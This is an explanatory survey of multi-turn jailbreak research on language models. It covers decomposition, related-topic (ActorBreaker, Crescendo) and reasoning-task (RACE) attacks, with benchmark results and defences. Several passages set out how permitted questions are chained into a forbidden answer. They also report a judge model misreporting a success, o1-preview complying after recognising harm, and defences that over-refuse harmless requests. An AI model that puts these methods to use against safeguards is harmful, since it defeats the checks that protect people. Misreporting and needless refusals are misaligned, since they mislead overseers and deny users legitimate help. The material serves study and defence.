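# Reaching a harmful goal through harmless-looking steps in conversations with language models

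## How permitted questions can lead to a forbidden answer

A chat assistant built on a large language model (a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next) usually refuses harmful requests, such as a direct request for help with a crime. Researchers call a successful way around such a refusal a jailbreak. Many early jailbreaks were single messages, often strangely worded, that a developer could block after seeing them once. Others take several messages. The attacker plans a series of questions that the assistant normally answers, and these lead to the harmful answer without his ever asking for it.

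In research on these attacks, a turn is one user message and the model's reply, a session is one continuous conversation made of turns, and a path is the planned sequence of topics or questions that leads from a harmless opening to the harmful goal. In experiments, a language model called the attacker usually plans the path and writes the questions for the tested model, which papers often call the "victim". A judge, usually another model but sometimes a person, decides whether the attack succeeded. In *SoK*, a review of the field, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) found 45 such methods up to August 2026 and described them all using these three roles.

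### Refusals, filters and lists of harmful requests

Language models learn from web text that includes plenty of harmful material, so after this initial training they can often answer harmful questions. Developers therefore add safety training, which teaches the model to behave acceptably. Among other things, the model usually learns to refuse requests that it identifies as harmful. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes such defences inside the model from those that developers place around it, of which filters are the most widely used in deployed products. An input filter examines the user's message, and an output filter examines the reply before the user gets it. A per-turn check is a refusal decision or filter that covers only the current question or reply.

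Researchers test safety training with fixed lists of things a model should not do. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such list, AdvBench, which contains 500 harmful strings of text and 500 harmful behaviours written as instructions. The researchers gave 388 behaviours to five commercial models without using any attack. GPT-4 complied with 8.0% of them and GPT-3.5 with 1.8%, while Claude 1, Claude 2 and PaLM-2 complied with none. So in 2023, safety training already mostly worked as developers wanted against direct requests.

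HarmBench, which Mazeika and colleagues published a year later, lists 510 behaviours in seven subject areas, including cybercrime and misinformation. Of these, 400 use only text and 110 involve an image. A hundred of the text behaviours come with a background passage that the request refers to. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), embedding a request in this kind of context makes jailbreaks substantially more successful.

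Attacks are usually measured by the attack success rate, which Mazeika and colleagues define as the percentage of test cases that elicit the harmful behaviour from the model. For attacks over several turns, it is more natural to measure the share of harmful goals for which the judge finds at least one success. Rates from different papers are hard to compare. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the maximum length of the model's reply could by itself shift the rate by up to 30%, and the choice of judge can matter more, as discussed below.

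### The launch day

In a harmless example, a firm plans to launch a product on one of the twenty working days in February. It gives its staff an assistant that may not tell them the date but may answer questions about hall bookings, blocked leave and courier arrivals, because they need this information to do their jobs.

A curious employee asks about all three. He learns that there are events in the main hall on the 4th, 11th, 18th and 25th, that the sales team may not take leave from the 15th to the 26th, and that a courier brings display stands on the 17th and collects them on the 19th. He now knows that the launch is on the 18th.

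Checking each question reveals very little, because the questions are about rooms, leave and deliveries, and none mentions a launch. Checking the replies reveals only four dates, a leave rule and a delivery slot, all of which the firm has cleared for release. The firm could block any reply containing the forbidden date, but the 18th also appears legitimately in the hall calendar, so the assistant would then be unable to tell anyone when the hall is free.

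A check on the whole conversation covers all three questions and replies, which is enough to work out that only one day fits. How the check should respond is less clear, because a colleague who has to repaint the hall, wants a week off and is expecting a parcel might ask much the same questions. If the employee spreads his questions over three sessions, a check that covers one session at a time has only one question and its reply to work with. A defender's observation scope is how much the defender can see at once, whether a turn, a session or several linked sessions.

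### Three kinds of path

The employee's path went through subquestions, each of which supplied part of the answer. He could instead have asked about people, objects and events connected with the launch, such as the photographer's diary or how the firm organised last year's launch. *LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024) builds paths of this kind from an actor network, a map of the people, objects, texts and events linked to a harmful topic. The employee could also have set the assistant a scheduling puzzle that never mentions a launch: on which day in February could one hold an event that needs the hall, the whole sales team and the display stands? The solution is the launch day. *Reasoning-Augmented Conversation for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns harmful requests into reasoning tasks in roughly this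 way.

These kinds of path can overlap. Li and colleagues group the reasoning method with the methods that split a question into parts, and they allow one method to have several labels. The distinction is still useful because each kind of path suggests a different explanation for why the individual steps are allowed.

### Who puts the answer together

Once the employee has his three replies, he can ask the assistant which day fits all of them, and the assistant will state the forbidden answer. He can also work out the day himself, in which case the assistant never states it.

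*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses this difference to define two kinds of attacker. The security adversary tries to make the tested model produce an output from a forbidden set. Scoring is yes or no, and the model is secure only if no question yields such an output. The inferential adversary wants to learn the forbidden answer, and succeeds if the replies make him surer of it, whether or not any reply contains it. Information leakage is the amount by which a set of replies raises his confidence. The paper implements this adversary as a decomposition attack, in which an attacker model splits the harmful question into acceptable subquestions, puts them to the tested model and combines the answers itself.

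Which defences can work depends largely on which of the two endings the attacker chooses. If the tested model states the answer, at least one reply contains it, so a refusal at that turn or an output filter on that reply can stop the attack without any knowledge of the earlier turns. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) gives some evidence that output filters sometimes catch such replies. It reports a manual test of an attack called Crescendo on seven models, using ten forbidden tasks with up to four attempts at each. The attack succeeded in all but one of the 70 cases, but in two of the successes, both on Google's Gemini Pro, a filter reacted to the finished output. This low count may reflect systems that had no such filter as much as filters that missed something.

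If the attacker assembles the answer himself, no single reply contains it for a filter to catch. More reliable refusals and more accurate filters help little, because the rules allowed each reply. Glukhov and colleagues tested this with biology and chemistry questions that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, flags when asked outright. They then had the same classifier check both the subquestions and the replies. Depending on the attacker model and the subject, it raised an average of 0.03 to 0.34 flags per attack, which typically took six exchanges. A conventional jailbreak method with the same attacker models triggered an average of 0.13 to 2.07 flags.

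A defender can still limit how many related questions the model answers, link requests over time and judge them together, or restrict who may ask. All of these measures burden honest users, so it is important to know how often real attackers need an answer assembled from permitted ones and how much it helps them.

### Early work, 2023 to 2024

The idea that permitted outputs might combine into a forbidden one is about as old as public chat assistants. In July 2023, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argued in *LLM Censorship* that developers had mistaken a computer security problem for a machine learning problem. They defined censorship as a function that lets a text through if it belongs to a permitted set and otherwise replaces it with a permitted one, such as a refusal. They then asked what such a function can achieve if it judges texts by their meaning.

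Part of their answer comes from the theory of computation. By Rice's theorem (1953), no general procedure can decide from a program's text whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour, so no filter can reliably sort all programs into harmful and harmless. They also showed that if a model can rewrite its output in a reversible code known only to the user, a filter must in principle permit everything or nothing. As they acknowledged, these are worst-case results. Real inputs are finite, the models of 2023 followed complicated instructions poorly, and an impossibility proof does not show how often a filter fails in ordinary use.

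Their argument about combination, which they called mosaic prompts, applies more directly to multi-turn attacks. They write a forbidden text as w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ), where the e's are permitted pieces and S is the structure that joins them. In the launch example, the pieces are the three replies, and S is the employee's knowledge that a launch needs the hall, the sales team and the stands on the same day. The attacker can collect each piece in a separate session, so when the filter checks one piece, it has neither the others nor S.

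The attack's weak point is S, since the attacker must already know it and must know which questions will produce the pieces. In the paper's extreme example, a model that may output single letters provides, in a sense, the parts of every forbidden text, but only someone who already knows the text can put the letters in order. According to the paper, the danger of cases between this one and the employee's can only be judged case by case. For defence, it recommends ordinary security tools, such as access controls and user monitoring.

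Experiments followed in 2024, on models that developers have since replaced. In February, in *Speak Out of Turn*, Zhou, Xiang and colleagues (2024) split each AdvBench request into two or three questions, then used the last turn to have the tested model combine or invert its earlier replies, so that the model itself stated the answer. When people did the splitting, GPT-4 as judge rated 39% of the conversations with GPT-4 and 81% of those with Gemini Pro harmful. The safety classifier Llama Guard rated only 9% and 20% of the same conversations harmful. Because the judges differed so much, the absolute figures mean little, and a comparison under one judge is more informative. When Zhou and colleagues put the subquestions in a single message, GPT-4 rated only about 10% and 22% of the results harmful. Spreading the questions over several turns therefore accounted for part of the effect, at least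 on those models.

Researchers at Microsoft published Crescendo in April. It opens with a general question about the topic, then builds each message on the model's previous reply to move the conversation towards the goal. Russinovich and colleagues compare it to the foot-in-the-door sales technique, in which agreeing to a small request makes a person more likely to agree to a larger one. Of the three kinds of path, it is closest to the one through related topics. They also automated the attack, using one model as the attacker and GPT-4 as the judge. They had to add a second judge to review the first, which sometimes acknowledged that an attack had worked but did not mark it as a success because doing so would break its safety rules.

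In *Imposter.AI* (Liu, Li and colleagues, July 2024), an uncensored model, one with few of the usual restrictions, drafts an outline of the harmful answer, a second model turns the outline into subquestions, and the tested model answers them. The uncensored model supplies the structure S that the attacker would otherwise need to know. This makes the marginal gain unclear, meaning what the attacker can do with the tested model beyond what he could do without it. Liu and colleagues had the tested model summarise the conversation at the end, partly so that they could compare the result fairly with single-message attacks, but an attacker could read the replies himself instead.

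Splitting questions contributed less in the work of Liu and colleagues than in that of Zhou and colleagues. On a sample of 50 questions, human raters scored the harmfulness of GPT-4's answers at 4.21 out of 5 when the questions were only reworded, and 4.30 when they were also split. Neither this attack nor the ones Liu and colleagues compared it with obtained anything harmful from Llama 2. The researchers end their introduction by asking how anyone can tell whether the ultimate intention of a conversation made of many questions is harmful.

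Researchers have offered four explanations of why a model permits every step towards an answer it would refuse to give all at once. Safety training may teach the model to refuse a harmful request but leave its answers on related topics unchanged. A reasoning task may hide the request, so that the model solves the problem without recognising the solution as the forbidden answer. Each permitted reply may reveal a little of the forbidden answer, so that even judging every reply correctly cannot prevent the replies from revealing it together. Or the harmful purpose may be visible only when the turns are read together, so that a check of one turn at a time cannot find it.

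## The view that safety training misses topics related to the harmful one

Ren and colleagues make the most detailed case for the first explanation, a gap in safety training. They base it on an automated attack, which they first published in October 2024 as ActorAttack and later renamed ActorBreaker.

The argument is that safety training covers less than pre-training, the initial stage of training on web text. In pre-training, a model learns which people, books and events go with which subjects, and many of these links join a harmless subject to a harmful one. A biography of a famous forger is harmless, for example, but it is related to forging banknotes. Safety training comes afterwards and uses far fewer examples, most of which pair a harmful request with a refusal. The model learns to refuse similar requests but still answers questions about the forger's life. In the launch example, the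 firm trains its assistant to refuse anyone who asks for the date, but doesn't train it on questions about the photographer's diary.

If Ren and colleagues are right, the weakness comes from a gap in the training examples, and developers can fix it with better examples. Researchers have since tried this several times, with mixed results.

### Ordinary questions and disguised ones

A model's training distribution is the mix of texts it learned from. A distribution shift occurs when people later give the model inputs of a different kind, and learned behaviour such as refusing may not carry over to them. Ren and colleagues use the term malicious distribution shift for cases where an attacker deliberately changes the form of a harmful request, for example by putting it into a cipher, a rarely used language, computer code or a role-play. In a natural distribution shift, the attacker leaves out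 the harmful request and asks ordinary questions on related subjects.

A request in cipher is unusual text, so a filter can look for it, and developers can add examples of each disguise to the training data. These defences are harder to apply to a question about a forger's life, which resembles text found throughout the pre-training data and is unusual only compared with the safety examples.

Developers seem to have become much better at dealing with disguised requests. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports roughly 50,000 attempts with such requests on each model, of which only 80 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 17 on Fable 5 produced a confirmed harmful answer. Single persuasive messages succeeded more often, in 3.00% of attempts on Opus 4.8, 0.42% on Fable 5 and 7.63% on the later Fable 5.1. This supports the view only indirectly, because persuasion is a different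 technique from asking about related topics, but it is what one would expect if safety training now covers disguises better than ordinary language.

Addepalli, Yerram and Suggala (2024) provide more direct support in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* They generated ordinary-sounding questions close in meaning to harmful ones that safety-trained models refuse, and found that models such as GPT-4 gave harmful answers to some of them. They used questions rather than planned conversations, so the gap that Ren and colleagues describe seems to exist even without a series of steps leading to the harmful goal.

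The word "natural" fits the wording of each ActorBreaker question, but it fits the conversation as a whole less well, because a model that knows the harmful goal chooses the questions and their order. An ordinary reader curious about a forger would probably not ask the same five questions in the same order.

### From an actor network to a conversation

To find related topics systematically, Ren and colleagues use the actor-network theory of the French sociologist Bruno Latour. In this theory, everything exists in a network of relationships in which many "actors" influence it, and non-human actors, such as books or machines, have the same standing as people. Ren and colleagues apply this to harmful content and define six types of actor by their role in the content's life: creation, execution, distribution, reception, facilitation and regulation. Creation actors are the source of an idea, and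 distribution actors help it to spread.

For the launch, examples of the six types might be the product's designer, the events team, the courier, the invited journalists, the hall manager and the safety inspector who approves the display stands. Each type can also include things, such as last year's launch film or the hall calendar.

The actor network is a tree with the harmful goal at the root, the six abstract types in the first layer, and specific names in the second. Each connection records how the named actor relates to the goal and is a possible starting point for a path. The researchers fix only the six types. For each new goal, the attacker model fills in the names and relationships from what it learned in pre-training.

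The attacker model then picks an actor and works out a chain of topics that leads from this actor to the goal. It writes the questions one at a time along the chain, and after each question it writes the reply it expects. Ren and colleagues call this self-talk. It produces a complete draft conversation without any contact with the tested model.

The questions then go to the tested model. Optionally, the attacker model can adapt to the replies. It drops a path if the tested model has no information about the actor, which is usually clear from the first reply, and it can reword a question after a refusal.

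Self-talk works only if the real replies resemble the predicted ones. Ren and colleagues expected that they would, because developers train their models on much the same web text. If so, one set of questions should work on many models. To check, they ran the attack on five models with and without the optional step. The step raised the average success rate from 72.7% to 81.2%. The gain was largest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 65.5% to 78.5%.

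So most of the attack's success did not depend on adapting to the model under attack. This fits the idea that the models share a weakness, but it does not show where the weakness comes from. Developers' safety data may also be similar. Ren and colleagues did not examine the pre-training or safety data of the models they tested, so they inferred the cause from how the attack behaves. The attack's success is also little evidence for or against Latour's theory, which this design uses as a checklist for finding topics.

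### The test on six models

Ren and colleagues tested the attack on six models from 2023 and 2024, using HarmBench. They built three conversations per goal, each starting from a different actor and containing at most five questions. GPT-4o was both the attacker model and the judge. It scored replies from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success.

The table compares ActorBreaker's attack success rates, in per cent, with those of Crescendo and ReNeLLM. ReNeLLM was on average the strongest of the eight single-message attacks tested.

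| Tested model | ActorBreaker | Crescendo | ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.5 | 60.0 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 84.5 | 62.0 | 69.5 |
| o1-preview | 60.0 | 14.0 | 12.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.5 | 38.0 | 55.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.0 | 60.0 | 68.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 85.5 | 62.0 | 24.5 |
| Average | 77.7 | 49.3 | 50.8 |

The paper's text and table differ on some average success rates. For Crescendo, the text gives 45.0% and the table gives 49.3%. For Chain of Attack, another multi-turn attack, the text gives 18.3% and the table gives 19.3%. The table's averages match the values in its columns. ActorBreaker has a large lead with either set of figures, but it had three different starting points for each goal, and extra attempts raise any attack's success rate.

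GPT-4o served as the attacker, the judge and one of the tested models, which is an obvious worry. To check the judge, Ren and colleagues had ten people rate each reply and took the majority view. The human ratings put the success rate at 88% on GPT-4o, 80% on Llama 3 8B and 70% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The GPT-4o judge's rates were 82%, 74% and 74%, so the judge did not inflate the results much in this test.

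With only two questions per conversation, the attack still succeeded on 51.0% of goals with GPT-4o and 74.0% with Llama 3 70B, so a long, gradual approach was not essential, at least for Llama 3 70B.

The result for o1-preview matters most for the theory. OpenAI had trained this model to reason at length before it answers, and no other attack in the test succeeded against it on more than 14% of goals. In one example from Ren and colleagues, the model's written reasoning first refers to OpenAI's content policy and identifies the harmful purpose, then works out an answer anyway. They take this as a reason to doubt that written reasoning shows how a model arrives at its answer. The example also raises a problem for their own explanation, because if safety training had simply never covered the topic, one would expect the reasoning to miss the harmful purpose. Although one example is not conclusive,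 it suggests that a model can identify the purpose and still fail to refuse.

### What safety classifiers make of the questions

Ren and colleagues also ran the questions through Meta's Llama Guard 2, which estimates the probability that a text is unsafe. They present the scores in a chart without exact values. In the conversations with both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ActorBreaker's questions scored far below the original harmful requests and also below Crescendo's questions. Chain of Attack's questions scored lower still in later turns. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the conversations drifting away from the harmful goal, which made the questions more innocent and the attack less effective.

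Newer classifiers differ widely on the same attack. *ICON* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a rival attack, reports how often three of them flagged ActorAttack's questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Llama Guard 3 flagged 9.5%, Llama Guard 4 flagged 22.0%, and WildGuard, from another research group, flagged 49.0%. WildGuard's result shows that not every classifier treats the questions as harmless. But the comparison includes only attack questions, so it does not show whether WildGuard would flag as many ordinary questions on the same subjects.

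An output filter has more evidence of harm to detect, since a successful ActorBreaker attack ends in a harmful reply. When Ren and colleagues also used Llama Guard 2 to judge the replies, it counted the attack as successful on 56% to 60% of goals, while human raters counted it as successful on 70% to 88%. A filter based on this classifier would therefore have missed some of the harmful replies but probably caught many of them.

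### Retests since 2025

Later papers often include ActorAttack as a point of comparison, and their results for it disagree wildly.

The highest figures come from Lin and colleagues, who tried ActorAttack on 200 harmful requests with models from late 2025. It succeeded on 95.0% of requests with GPT-5.1, 89.0% with Gemini 3 Pro and 85.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their judge, again GPT-4o, used StrongREJECT, a harmfulness score from 0 to 1, and counted 0.25 or more as a success. This threshold is lenient, but it does not fully explain the high success rates, because the average scores were well above it, at 0.87 for GPT-5.1, 0.79 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.65 for Gemini 3 Pro. The attacker may also have been more persistent than in the original test by Ren and colleagues, which averaged 8.7 messages per goal. Lin and colleagues report that ActorAttack needed nearly 70 messages to reach 85% success.

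Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA*, found that Crescendo outperformed ActorAttack, reversing their order in the original test. They allowed one attempt per goal, judged only the last reply, and used the classifier that comes with HarmBench. ActorAttack succeeded on 7.7% of HarmBench goals with Qwen 2.5 3B, 9.6% with Llama 3.1 8B and 11.5% with GPT-4.1 mini, while Crescendo averaged 40.9% on the same models.

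Their results for gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, suggest why. On 91.7% of HarmBench goals, the model's last reply contained no refusal phrase, the highest share for any attack they tried. But the HarmBench classifier rated only 14.1% of the replies harmful, and a second judge only 3.2%. The questions had drifted away from the harmful goals, the same fault that Ren and colleagues had found in Chain of Attack. One conversation planned around a serious crime ended with the model answering a question about how a well-known fraudster had influenced modern security practice.

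These results partly support the theory. As Ren and colleagues claim, models do answer questions on topics related to harmful ones, and in this test they did so almost without exception. But a good assistant should usually answer such questions, and asking about related topics often doesn't lead to the harmful answer. A judge that mainly checks for refusals will count many of these conversations as successful attacks.

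Feng and colleagues also report a small test of whether attacks transfer between models. ActorAttack succeeded on only about a dozen HarmBench goals with Qwen 2.5 3B, but for half of these, the same questions also worked on Llama 3.1 8B. That rate is about five times the attack's overall success rate on Llama 3.1 8B. Either the two models share particular gaps, or a few of the goals are easy to reach with any model.

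Other retests fall in between. Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *X-Teaming*, report ActorAttack success rates of 42.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 68.6% for DeepSeek V3. It is unclear whether the leading models of 2026 still have this gap, because none of these retests covers them. Even *Reject, Remember, Retry*, published in October 2026, uses ActorAttack as a baseline but tests models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

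### Adding conversations to safety training

Most safety data consists of single questions with single answers, so Ren and colleagues propose adding conversations. They took 600 harmful instructions, none of which overlapped with HarmBench, and used ActorBreaker to generate conversations from them. A judge found the first harmful reply in each conversation, and the researchers replaced it with a refusal. This gave 1,680 training examples, which they mixed with twice as many ordinary instruction examples to keep the model useful.

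They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B by training it briefly on the mixture. ActorBreaker's success rate fell from 78% to 32%, but the model got worse at some other tasks. Its score fell from 77.9 to 73.3 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 58.5 to 52.4 on HumanEval, a programming test. Its rating for general conversation fell from 6.6 to 6.0 out of 10, while its score on a broad knowledge test hardly changed.

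With only 500 of the examples, the success rate had already fallen to 34%, and the score on HumanEval, a programming test, was 55.5. Adding the other 1,180 examples lowered the success rate by two more points and the HumanEval score by three. More data of the same kind would evidently not have helped much.

The training method made a bigger difference. Ren and colleagues also tried Circuit Breaker, which changes the model's internal representations so that it cannot easily continue with harmful output, rather than simply showing it refusals. With only single-message data, Circuit Breaker reduced ActorBreaker's success rate to 28.0%, slightly lower than ordinary fine-tuning on the new conversations did. Adding the conversations lowered the rate to 16.5%. Circuit Breaker's result without the conversations is hard to reconcile with the view that missing examples are the whole problem.

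Ren and colleagues tested the fine-tuned model's usefulness on four tests covering mathematics, knowledge, programming and conversation, but did not measure how often it refuses harmless questions. The most likely side effect of training a model to refuse in conversations on related topics is that it also refuses people who are merely interested in those topics.

### Training against one attack and testing with another

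Ren and colleagues took all the conversations they added from ActorBreaker and used the same attack in their test. Rahman and colleagues looked at what happens when the test uses a different attack. Their own attack, X-Teaming, plans each conversation around an invented persona and context and adapts to the tested model's replies. They used it to build a much larger data set, XGuard-Train, with 30,000 conversations based on 10,000 harmful behaviours in 13 risk categories. As in the earlier work, they replaced harmful replies with refusals.

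They then trained three versions each of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. One version had only general instruction data, one also had the conversations from Ren and colleagues, and one had 14,000 conversations from XGuard-Train instead. The table gives the success rates of both attacks in per cent.

| Model and safety data | ActorAttack | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general data only | 44.0 | 80.5 |
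| Llama 3.1 8B, ActorAttack conversations | 8.9 | 49.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, XGuard-Train | 18.9 | 22.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general data only | 21.4 | 79.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, ActorAttack conversations | 8.8 | 77.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, XGuard-Train | 18.2 | 40.9 |

For the two Llama models trained on safety conversations, the X-Teaming figures above come from the paper's text. Its table gives 93.7% and 52.2% instead, marked as results from a stronger version of the attack with more plans and longer conversations. The figures in the text are lower and presumably come from the usual version. The larger data set does better in both sets of figures.

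Each data set protected best against the attack that had produced it. On Qwen, training on the ActorAttack conversations more than halved ActorAttack's success rate but left X-Teaming's almost unchanged. Rahman and colleagues conclude that the earlier data had fitted the model too closely to one attack. In an earlier test of theirs, the protection was somewhat broader. Llama 3 8B trained on the ActorAttack conversations also resisted Crescendo, which succeeded 12.0% of the time, compared with 60.0% without that training, but X-Teaming still succeeded on 91.8% of goals. Protection against one attack can carry over to others, but perhaps mostly to weaker ones.

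The new data also did some harm to the models' other abilities. Qwen solved 70% of the GSM8K problems with general data only, 63% with XGuard-Train and 33% with the ActorAttack conversations. On Llama the differences were at most two points.

### Whether more examples can cover the rest

The topics related to a harmful goal have no clear boundary, and an attacker model can always find another person, book or event, so no data set can list them all. But safety training does not need a complete list, because a model also learns to handle cases that resemble its examples. The coverage of the training depends on how far the model generalises from those examples.

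Safety training seems to extend to new harmful goals quite easily. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained several defences on the same conversations, drawn from five families of multi-turn attack built around AdvBench behaviours. In their own defence, the model writes a short assessment of what the user wants, then a decision to comply or refuse, then its reply. With one version of this defence, Llama 3.1 8B replied safely to 99.5% of attacks built around HarmBench behaviours, which were not used in training, compared with 62.5% before this training.

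The same defence generalises less well to new ways of attacking. On a collection of jailbreak conversations written by people, it raised the safe rate from 38.0% to only 58.5%. A second version, which used another model to score the replies during training, reached 71.1%. *MUSE* (2025) describes a different training method and reports strong generalisation across model sizes and architectures, but in the comparison by Ma and colleagues its benefit varied widely. It raised the average safe rate from 59.9% to 67.2% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 46.1% to 85.7% on Qwen3 8B.

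All the methods in this comparison had the same examples, so the differences between them must come from how the training used them. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average safe rate ranged from 60.6% for the weakest method to 92.9% for the strongest, which agrees with the Circuit Breaker result. Data from related topics helps, but a developer with a fixed set of conversations can still gain a lot from a better method.

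The stronger defences also refused more harmless requests. Ma and colleagues measured this with two sets of harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones. The version that did best on HarmBench refused 20.4% of the first set and 54.4% of the second, compared with 10.0% and 30.0% for the untrained Llama model. For Qwen3 8B, refusals on the second set rose from 15.6% to 56.8%. In effect, part of the gain in safety came from refusing more questions on related topics, including harmless ones.

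In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) think this happens because most defences of this kind learn to match the conversations they were trained on, and so cannot tell a sensitive but harmless conversation from one heading towards harm. They therefore trained their model on 600 harmless conversations about sensitive subjects, along with 4,000 attacks and 2,400 ordinary conversations, and taught it to weigh an innocent and a hostile reading of each conversation before replying. With Llama 3.1 8B, attacks succeeded 14.5% of the time on average, against 74.9% without any defence, and the model still answered 93.3% of the harmless requests in tests of excessive refusal. Five of the seven attacks tested had also been used to produce the training data, so the 14.5% average overstates the protection against unfamiliar attacks. The result on harmless requests is more encouraging and suggests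 that examples of what to answer near a harmful topic deserve as much attention as examples of what to refuse.

Ren and colleagues describe their remedy as extending safety training to the wider range of meanings around harmful requests, but their data does not train a model to refuse questions about related topics. It leaves the early replies in each conversation unchanged and adds a refusal only where a reply would itself be harmful. Ma and colleagues reward the model only for its decision in the final turn. Both defences leave the related topics open and train the model to refuse at the harmful step, whatever came before it. This makes the task more manageable, since there are far fewer kinds of harmful reply than routes to them. However, the training needs a harmful reply to work on, and a decomposition attack may not contain one, which would leave nowhere in the conversation to put the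 refusal.

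## The view that a reasoning task hides the request from the model

The second explanation is that the weakness comes from the form of the question. Ying and colleagues argued this in February 2025 with an attack called RACE, which rewrites a harmful request as a problem to solve. In their account, the tested model focuses on solving the problem and does not detect that the solution is the forbidden answer.

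Attacks that move through related topics, such as ActorBreaker, change the subject of the conversation. RACE may leave the harmful subject in plain view and instead change the kind of task. Safety examples on neighbouring subjects would probably do little against a scheduling puzzle whose solution is the launch day. The model would have to consider what the solution amounts to before giving it.

Ying and colleagues tried four kinds of task. In a mathematical version of the launch example, the model would calculate the first date that satisfies three constraints. In a common-sense version, it would guess why a sales team isn't allowed to take leave in a particular fortnight. In a symbolic version, it would work out what follows from formal rules, such as "a booked hall and delivered stands imply an event". In a causal version, it would identify which change of plan would force the firm to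 move the event.

The kind of reasoning task seems to matter little. On three open models, attacks using common-sense tasks succeeded 93.3% of the time, mathematical ones 89.3%, causal ones 86.0% and symbolic ones 85.3%. The gap between the highest and lowest is about 12 conversations in 150. The most demanding tasks did not work best, as they should have if hard problems hid the request by taking up the model's attention.

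### Three turns and two endings

Ying and colleagues describe the conversation as a finite state machine, a computer science model made of a set of states and rules for moving between them. A turnstile, for example, is locked until someone inserts a coin, then unlocked until someone walks through. In RACE, a state is a point in the conversation, and each new question can trigger a move to another state.

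The attack ends when the machine reaches the success state, because a reply contains the forbidden content, or the failure state, because the conversation has passed its turn limit. If the tested model answers without giving that content, the machine moves to the next ordinary state, and the attacker model builds on the answer. If the tested model refuses, the machine stays where it is. The default limit is three turns, which would be enough for the employee to ask about the hall, then the courier, and then which day fits both.

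Nothing in this machine is specific to reasoning, and it would also describe Crescendo. RACE differs in the kind of question it uses and how it chooses among candidate questions.

RACE also uses the same model as both the attacker and the tested model, in separate roles. Ying and colleagues argue that each role, taken alone, appears to be doing legitimate reasoning. This is easier to accept for the answering role than for the attacking one, which receives the harmful request in full and writes questions that lead to it. Using one model for both roles also makes it harder to compare models. A more capable tested model faces a more capable attacker, so a high success rate may reflect better questions as much as weaker defences. *MJ* (2026), which introduces a rival attack, makes the related criticism that RACE and similar methods rely heavily on the natural abilities of large attacker models.

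### Which question brings the answer closer

To keep the conversation from drifting, RACE needs a way to tell whether a question brings the harmful answer closer. Ying and colleagues take theirs from information theory:

IG(C, q) = H(r | C) − H(r | C, q)

Here C is the conversation so far, q is a candidate question and r is the answer to the original harmful request. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and the information gain IG is how much the question reduces it. If n answers are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ n bits, so one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

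Before the employee asks anything, the launch could be on any of twenty working days. The table goes through his three questions in the order he asked them.

| Latest reply | Days still possible | Uncertainty in bits | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 4.32 | |
| Hall bookings | 4 | 2.00 | 2.32 |
| Blocked leave | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Courier dates | 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The gain from a question depends on what came before it. If the employee had started with the courier, only the 17th, 18th and 19th would have remained, a gain of 2.74 bits. The hall calendar would then have identified the date, and the question about leave would have added nothing. A question about the canteen menu gains nothing at any point. The formula doesn't account for refusals. Asking outright for the date would gain all 4.32 bits if the assistant answered, but it will refuse.

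The calculation is simple because there are only twenty possible answers and the replies are already known. An attacker model has to estimate the gain before it sends the question, and nobody can list every possible answer to a harmful request with its probability. Ying and colleagues therefore replaced the formula with two scores from 0 to 9. The attacker model scores each candidate question on how closely it relates to the harmful request and on how much new information it would bring, then picks the question with the highest product. The formula describes what the attack aims for more than what it measures, because this product is not a number of bits.

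The marks do seem to help somewhat. Without this selection step, the success rate on the open models fell by up to 14 percentage points, or 7 requests out of 50. But the method plans only one question ahead, so, as Ying and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot choose a weaker question now to make a later one more effective.

### The results and the two lists of requests

Ying and colleagues tested RACE on six models without a built-in reasoning stage: Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2 7B, GLM-4 9B, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They used the 400 text behaviours in HarmBench and 50 AdvBench requests without near-duplicates. The table gives average success rates in per cent, calculated from their results for each model. TAP is an older attack that repeatedly rewrites a single message. The self-reminder is a defence that prompts the model to check whether its reply is safe.

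| Attack | AdvBench subset | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 2.3 | 12.8 |
| TAP | 72.0 | 54.7 |
| RACE | 91.3 | 66.7 |
| RACE against the self-reminder | 71.0 | 50.5 |

Ying and colleagues attribute the lower rates on HarmBench to its more varied and complex requests. But the models complied with direct HarmBench requests more than five times as often as with direct AdvBench ones, so HarmBench requests aren't simply harder to get answered. AdvBench requests are probably so plainly harmful that models refuse nearly all of them when asked directly, yet general enough that many replies to a reasoning task count as answers.

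The HarmBench figure is the better guide to how well the attack works because it covers eight times as many requests. RACE's advantage on HarmBench is also less consistent. It beat TAP by half a point or less on Gemma and Qwen, and most of its lead came from the other four models, especially GLM and GPT-4o.

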